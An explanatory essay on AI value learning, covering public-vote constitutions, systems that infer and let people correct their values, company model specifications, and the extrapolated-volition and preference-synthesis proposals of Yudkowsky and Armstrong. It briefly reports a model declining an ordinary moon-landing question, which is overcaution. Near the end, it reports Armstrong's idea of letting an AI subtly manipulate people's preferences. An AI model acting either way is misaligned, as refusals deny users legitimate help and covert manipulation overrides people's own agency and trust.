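### Principles chosen by public vote

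Another method starts with statements that people write themselves. Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, has a language model compare pairs of answers using a written list of principles, the "constitution", and trains a chatbot on the comparisons. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write the list. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

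Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements about things that training on principles could not change, which left 275.

Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and in this case it found two. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which for two groups is:

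consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. If 95% of the first group and 50% of the second support a statement, it has 80% support overall but a consensus of only 0.48. A statement with 75% support in both groups has less support overall but a higher consensus, 0.56. The researchers kept the statements with the highest consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group.

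They then merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training identical.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's gave more weight to objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The models differed less than one might expect:

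| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

Raters also compared how harmless the models were. The models' scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely significant, and it is unclear which model did better because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in the text.

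The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model's advantage was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. These differences suggest that the principles had some effect, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) also noted that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. Huang and colleagues also let the model choose between conflicting principles.

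The selection rule limits what a system can learn about any one operator. A view needs 85% support in both groups to be included, so the constitution mostly records what an operator shares with nearly everyone else. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score protects a minority that is large and distinct enough for Polis to treat it as a group, but not someone whose views are unusual within her own group.

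The votes are also hard to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the statements in an earlier account of the project included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", which look more like a taste and a policy than values. Two people who vote for "The AI should always do the right thing" may disagree about what is right in nearly every case. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis votes of their own, each with 300 Americans, and participants rated the process as less legitimate than those in the moral graph study rated theirs. But participants in the moral graph study also had a personal interview with an attentive chatbot, which may account for some of the difference.

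### Checking what a system has inferred

Interviews take time, and people may not mention everything that influences them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a system that infers what someone values from a few choices, states its inferences in plain English and lets that person correct them. They ran the same experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, which allows a comparison between moral values and tastes.

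The system represents each option by 4,096 numbers from a language model, and 20 choices are far too few to learn a separate weight for each number. It therefore uses ten dimensions that people might care about, and needs to learn only ten weights per person. A language model writes reasons for choosing one option over another, groups them into the ten named dimensions and judges which of two options scores higher on each. The dimensions for the dilemmas included moral integrity, social harmony, tradition and privacy, and those for films included emotional depth, action and humour.

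In one version of the experiment, people only made choices. In the others, they saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could either affirm or remove each one or move it along a five-step scale from "downplay" to "prioritize". The system picks the weights, w, that minimise:

misfit to her choices + (λ/2) × |w|² + (μ/2) × |w − w₀|²

Here w₀ is the set of weights that her corrections imply. The λ term keeps the weights small, which helps when there are few choices, and μ controls how much her corrections count.

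Wojtowicz and colleagues tested each model on choices it had not learned from. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points. The first row compares the ten named dimensions with ten random ones, and the other rows show the gain from adding people's corrections to the named dimensions.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
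| Move inferences along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains except the −0.7 are statistically significant. Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

These results do not show that moral values are harder to recover than tastes. Two of the three gains over the baseline were larger for dilemmas, but that could be because the baseline did worse there. A fair comparison would need the final accuracy for each topic and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The kidney studies measured that rate, but this experiment did not.

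Participants also compared two written summaries of their preferences, only one of which used their corrections. They preferred that one for both subjects, but by about twice as much for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words. That seems plausible, since most people know whether they like action films, while "social harmony" could mean many things.

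People's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. For films, participants who could affirm or remove inferences clearly preferred the resulting summaries, although their feedback had not improved the predictions. This is a reason for caution about the finding that 89.1% of participants in the moral graph study felt well represented, because a description can feel right to someone without helping a system predict what they would do or endorse.

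The dilemmas raise a further problem that films largely avoid. The question was which action is "more ethical or understandable", and people can understand an action they consider wrong. Some of the ten dimensions, such as efficiency and creativity, are not especially moral. A language model also labelled which actions show more moral integrity. Suppose someone thinks it right to lie to a dying relative to spare him distress, and the model scores lying as low in integrity. The system might tell her, "You downplay moral integrity." If she corrects this to "prioritize", it will predict that she favours telling the truth, and its predictions will get worse even though her correction was sincere. To fix this, people would need to be able to edit what the dimension means as well as how much it matters to them. Flanigan and Si's proposal to ask for a person's priorities first, and keep several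 readings of each open, would partly address this.

### Values that companies write down

The companies that make the leading chatbots have supported some of this research. OpenAI helped to fund the moral graph study, and several of the researchers behind the public constitution worked at Anthropic. But the documents that set out how their models should behave are still mostly the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behaviour and says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets its boundaries and trains models to respect them. Businesses that build on the models can direct them within those boundaries, and users can direct them within the limits that OpenAI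 and those businesses set.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company chose these values, but the first requires a model to learn about other people's. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model should serve what people value, within the company's boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. Newsroom America adds that a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

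This is a form of operator value learning, although the model does it during ordinary use, not in a separate interview. Suppose the driver asks her assistant for the fastest way to work, and the assistant remembers her saying that people who speed past schools should be ashamed of themselves. Both the instruction and the remark are evidence of what she values, and the assistant has to decide how much weight to give each. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A conflict between someone's instruction and her stated values could easily be a hard case.

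The Spec is also an aim, not a description of current models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully meet the new version and it is exploring new ways to train them. The report compares the Spec to Anthropic's written constitution, which is also meant to guide models and make the values behind them more transparent.

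Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would approve of part of this arrangement. They think an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, as a doctor or teacher should meet the standards of the job, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. A company specification is a standard of this kind, but they want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on it. Even with an agreed standard, an assistant would still need to learn about the person it serves. A good assistant to the participant in the abortion interview would need to know what she believes, including what her values card left out.

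## Working out what people would value on reflection

The participant in the abortion interview had changed her mind since college. Even an assistant that had learned her values accurately back then would have helped her do something she now considers murder. Two researchers have each proposed looking for the values people would endorse with more knowledge and thought, rather than the values they act on today. One of the proposals, neither of which has been built, covers humanity as a whole, while the other covers a single person and stays much closer to what she already thinks.

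### Fred's volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. Suppose a machine could look inside Fred's mind and found that his real motive is hatred of Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The machine can reach this result from Fred's own moral belief and his wish about his own character, without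 a rule against murder. If Fred had neither, this argument would not rule out the killing.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". He added the last condition because people's morals develop through contact with others. The AI would also leave out any desire that a person would not want counted.

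Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction of what someone would want on reflection. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wishes to the person today. "Spread" is how unpredictable those wishes are, and "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not given one.

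Distance matters most for a personal assistant. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life you should not act on a guess about a friend's volition unless the friend would readily agree with it, and that you should drop the guess if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allows a superintelligence to go further, but an assistant that helps one driver get to work is in much the same position as a person helping a friend.

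### Where people agree and where they don't

"Coherent" refers to agreement between people's extrapolated volitions. Yudkowsky counts how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wants the system to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

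Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky reclassified them as a guess about what humanity might choose. He had come to see the process as a starting point, with the main purpose of working out what people would want to replace it with. Rules that required wide agreement from the start could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt.

When people's volitions diverge, the system should not intervene. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over pizza toppings. If it finds no agreement even about the paperclips, its designers have probably defined extrapolation badly. If the system finds only chaos,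 Yudkowsky wants it to shut down safely instead of guessing.

This is a sensible limit on a superintelligence, but it makes the proposal less useful for learning one operator's values. If humanity would stay divided over abortion even after reflection, the process would give the participant's assistant no guidance on it.

People might also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of people would, on reflection, be selfish and approve a rule that let anyone create conscious beings on a computer and torture them. He refuses to build in a bill of rights, because then the programmers would be deciding for everyone. He would accept a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. But a judge from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have stopped it because of interracial marriage.

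A small minority could cause trouble too. Arbital had suggested that vegans could protect animals even if few people shared their views, because they would care about the issue far more than their opponents did. It cited a bargaining scheme proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to the scheme's fallback, under which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the fallback is worth:

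0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in exchange for avoiding it. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator as a fallback. He adds that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

### Building a utility function from one person's judgments

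Stuart Armstrong starts from the result he proved with Mindermann, that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), about version 0.9 of his programme, he says that people's preferences are in their mental models. For example, someone might imagine going to the cinema with a friend and judge that better than going alone. He calls this judgement a partial preference because it covers only a small part of the world.

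A system would collect such judgments by asking people short hypothetical questions or predicting their answers. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could create new preferences. In an earlier sketch, *a theory of human values*, Armstrong discards judgments that people would make only in very unusual situations, since drugs or brain surgery could make someone endorse almost anything. For the same reason, he gives no direct weight to the preferences that Yudkowsky's process would produce, which count only if the person already wishes hers were more like them.

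The system then combines the judgments into a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. It groups similar judgments, extends them to new cases, and puts them on a common scale. In the version Armstrong described to the Future of Life Institute, the best outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. The system multiplies each judgment by a weight for how strongly the person feels, and adds up the results. Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity differently, because they seem more fragile. Adding them up would allow one part of someone's identity to nearly disappear, since scores of 1 and 9 have the same total as 5 and 5. He instead combines these preferences with a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score.

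People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences. They raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about, and strong ones can change how preferences are combined.

Armstrong's procedure treats moral preferences differently from other preferences only if the person does, for example by wanting her principles to count for more than her convenience. He mentions giving moral preferences priority when combining different people's utility functions, but leaves that outside the programme.

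### The driver in a hurry

Out of habit, the driver speeds past the school at 45. Her principle is that this is wrong and she should drive at 30, even if that makes her later. She also wishes she didn't mind so much when she arrives.

Armstrong's scheme gives weight only to any judgment behind the habit, not to the habit itself. Here the judgment is that arriving early is better, and we can give it a weight of 3. Driving slowly past the school has a weight of 2, ten more minutes in bed a weight of 1, and her wish a weight of 1.5. In Armstrong's worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, a meta-preference against a preference reduces that preference's weight by the weight of the meta-preference, so her wish lowers the weight on being early from 3 to 1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we score each outcome by adding up the full weights of the preferences it satisfies.

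| Option | Without the wish | Wish to be less ruled by the clock | Wish to worry less about rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at the usual time and speed | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Leave at the usual time and slow down | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Leave ten minutes earlier and slow down | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the first two columns, the best option is to leave earlier, which satisfies both her principle and her liking for being early. Armstrong expects such compromises to be common, because two preferences are rarely complete opposites. Her wish makes a difference on mornings when she oversleeps and can no longer leave early, because the system would then help her to slow down instead of helping her to speed.

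In the last column, she instead wishes to worry less about rules, again with a weight of 1.5. This lowers the weight on driving slowly from 2 to 0.5, and speeding becomes the best option every morning. The same arithmetic that strengthened her moral principle against her habit can also nearly eliminate the principle. Many people would say that a wish to be more relaxed should not outweigh a moral principle so easily, but the synthesis takes that view into account only if she holds it herself.

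The weights also need to be fairly accurate. On mornings when she oversleeps, the answer changes once her wish to be less hurried has a weight above 1, and nobody can reliably tell a weight of 0.8 from one of 1.2. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that small changes in the weights could change the outcome a great deal without making it much worse by ordinary human standards. That may be true of a whole society's future, but here a small change decides between keeping her principle and breaking it.

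### A robot sorting eggs and cubes

*Full toy model for preference learning* is the only detailed demonstration of the procedure. In it, an imaginary robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers the right bin to the wrong one with a weight of 20 for cubes and 17 for eggs. It also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This changes the weights to 19 and 18, and a meta-preference of 1.5 would have made them equal. A second meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only the bins should matter. It removes two preferences about the conveyor belt, which have weights of 2 and 1.

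Armstrong invented all the robot's preferences because he couldn't find a suitable existing agent, and he assumed that machine learning could group the robot's answers. The example therefore checks that the arithmetic gives a usable result, but does not test whether a system could find preferences in anyone's mind.

The robot then comes across purple cubes. It could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or sort them into their own bins, and its original preferences don't determine which is right. Moral values raise the same difficulty when the world changes. Armstrong later studied this problem as "concept extrapolation", the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Concept extrapolation means extending a concept sensibly to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

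The moral graph study comes closest to a test with people, but no system in it predicted what participants would think after reflecting for themselves.

### What a system would read in the mind

Neither proposal fully explains what in a person's mind counts as a value. Sotala (2016) suggests in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that values are concepts people associate with positive or negative feelings. In his account, people come to value a concept because it covers situations that were rewarding in the past, and eventually they value those situations for their own sake. As evidence, he cites a study in which teenagers' feelings about images connected with health predicted their behaviour.

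He argues that choices are too crude a guide to what people value. In one experiment, children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A system that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

Sotala also distinguishes wanting something from liking it, which depend on different processes in the brain. He bases values mainly on liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it is also a normative assumption, like treating the walker's doughnut lunch as a lapse.

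For moral values, Sotala relies on Jonathan Haidt's theory that most moral judgments begin as quick feelings of approval or disapproval, with the reasons added later. If so, a system might find the driver's moral value in her discomfort at the thought of speeding past the school. But people also have strong feelings that aren't moral, such as a fear of spiders or a dislike of bad coffee. Sotala treats moral intuitions as one source of feeling among several, and he doesn't explain how a system could distinguish them from the others.

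Someone might also hold a principle without feeling strongly about it. A system that learned values only from feelings could miss a conviction that someone had reached by argument, whereas Armstrong's partial preferences would include it. Sotala acknowledges that less emotional people tend to judge moral dilemmas by their consequences, which his account would not have predicted. He also says the account does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

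### The order of reflection

Sotala points out that the order in which someone considers moral dilemmas might determine her conclusions, because an intuition that loses one dilemma may be weaker in the next. Suppose loyalty has a strength of 5, honesty 4 and kindness 3, and an intuition drops by 2 when it loses. If she first considers loyalty against honesty, honesty loses and falls to 2, so it then loses to kindness as well. If she starts with honesty against kindness, honesty wins, although her initial intuitions are the same and she makes no mistake in either order.

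Armstrong accepts that the order in which people receive information can change the preferences they end up with, which is one of his reasons for aiming at an adequate result instead of an ideal one. Yudkowsky would count this variation as spread and have the system leave people's options open where the spread is large. That would protect the woman from an arbitrary answer, but it might also leave her without guidance in many of the cases where she most wanted it.

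Philosophers have faced the same problem. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that something is right if an ideal observer who knows all the facts, is impartial and reasons consistently would approve of it. Later theories replaced this observer with a fully informed version of oneself. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adopts a theory of this type, in which what is right is what our own decision-making would conclude after extrapolation. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Helm also recommended ideal preference theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. But in the 1990s, critics such as Connie Rosati and David Sobel had questioned whether one person could take in everything relevant to such a judgment, since each experience may change how she responds to the next. If they are right, more computing power won't solve the problem, because there may be no single answer to compute.

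### Who decides what counts as an improvement

Extrapolating a person's values requires choosing which changes to their thinking count as improvements. Yudkowsky chose more knowledge and faster thinking, but the woman in the abortion interview might say that people become wiser through prayer. He replies that the process would count prayer if she would want it to, since it extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated. The programmers still have to write the initial definition that the process uses to find out what she would want. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. He can accept any of them as long as people end up somewhere good to live. Arbital describes even phrases such as "know more" as seemingly value-laden, and gives this as one reason not to attempt the proposal with a first advanced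 AI.

Armstrong worries more about how far the process could go. He imagines someone who wants to be more compassionate and keeps creating more compassionate versions of himself. Successive versions come to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and the last removes humanity because of the damage it does to mountains. The original person would be appalled by this outcome, even though each version approved of the next.

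Armstrong distrusts reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict. John Rawls, who coined the term, saw reaching this state as a way to justify moral principles. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that someone with very simple preferences, or none, can easily reach equilibrium. If many different people would end up in the same place, he argues, the process must be discarding much of what they started with. He wants a result that is consistent and close to the person's starting point.

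Staying close to people's existing values has a drawback, because Armstrong's method corrects factual errors but preserves cruelty. A bigot who doesn't want to change will get a bigoted utility function. In the comments on *a theory of human values*, one reader objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. But someone has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible, and a designer who does so adds his own values.

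Researchers also disagree about whether one utility function can represent a person's values. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses impossibility theorems from ethics to argue that it is a mistake to give an AI a single utility function when its goals cannot be reduced to one another. Armstrong answers that a utility function can represent even strict rules, by assigning 1 to obeying all of them and 0 to breaking any. That is true, but by default he adds preferences together, which lets other preferences outweigh a principle, as happened with honesty in the simulated shop.

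### How much learned values should change

A system that froze people's current values would preserve their moral mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and that some of our own practices may look just as bad to our descendants. Sotala calls this danger value lock-in. But if values can change freely, they may change for bad reasons, such as fatigue, which may have caused some of the changes in the kidney study.

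Armstrong's utility function describes a person at one moment or over a short period. It allows for people learning new facts. For example, the driver may not know that braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a car doing 45 needs more than twice as far to brake as one doing 30. Learning this could make her slow down without changing how much she values children's safety. But coming to believe that animals matter as much as children would change her values. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had not captured everything people mean by moral improvement, and called this "a large hole".

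He also expects people to reject any machine's account of their values simply because a machine produced it. He suggests involving them in the process and, if they still refuse, considers letting the AI subtly manipulate their preferences towards the result. Sotala considers nudging people towards values that are easier to satisfy, but only if the change is acceptable under their present values. The driver would be easier to satisfy if she stopped caring about the school, but she would presumably object to an assistant that tried to make her stop.

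For a single operator, Yudkowsky's rule about friends is a better guide than either full proposal. An assistant could tell the driver about braking distances, point out that her wish to be less hurried conflicts with how she spends her mornings, and ask whether she wants to change anything. If she listens and still disagrees, the assistant should leave its record of her values unchanged.
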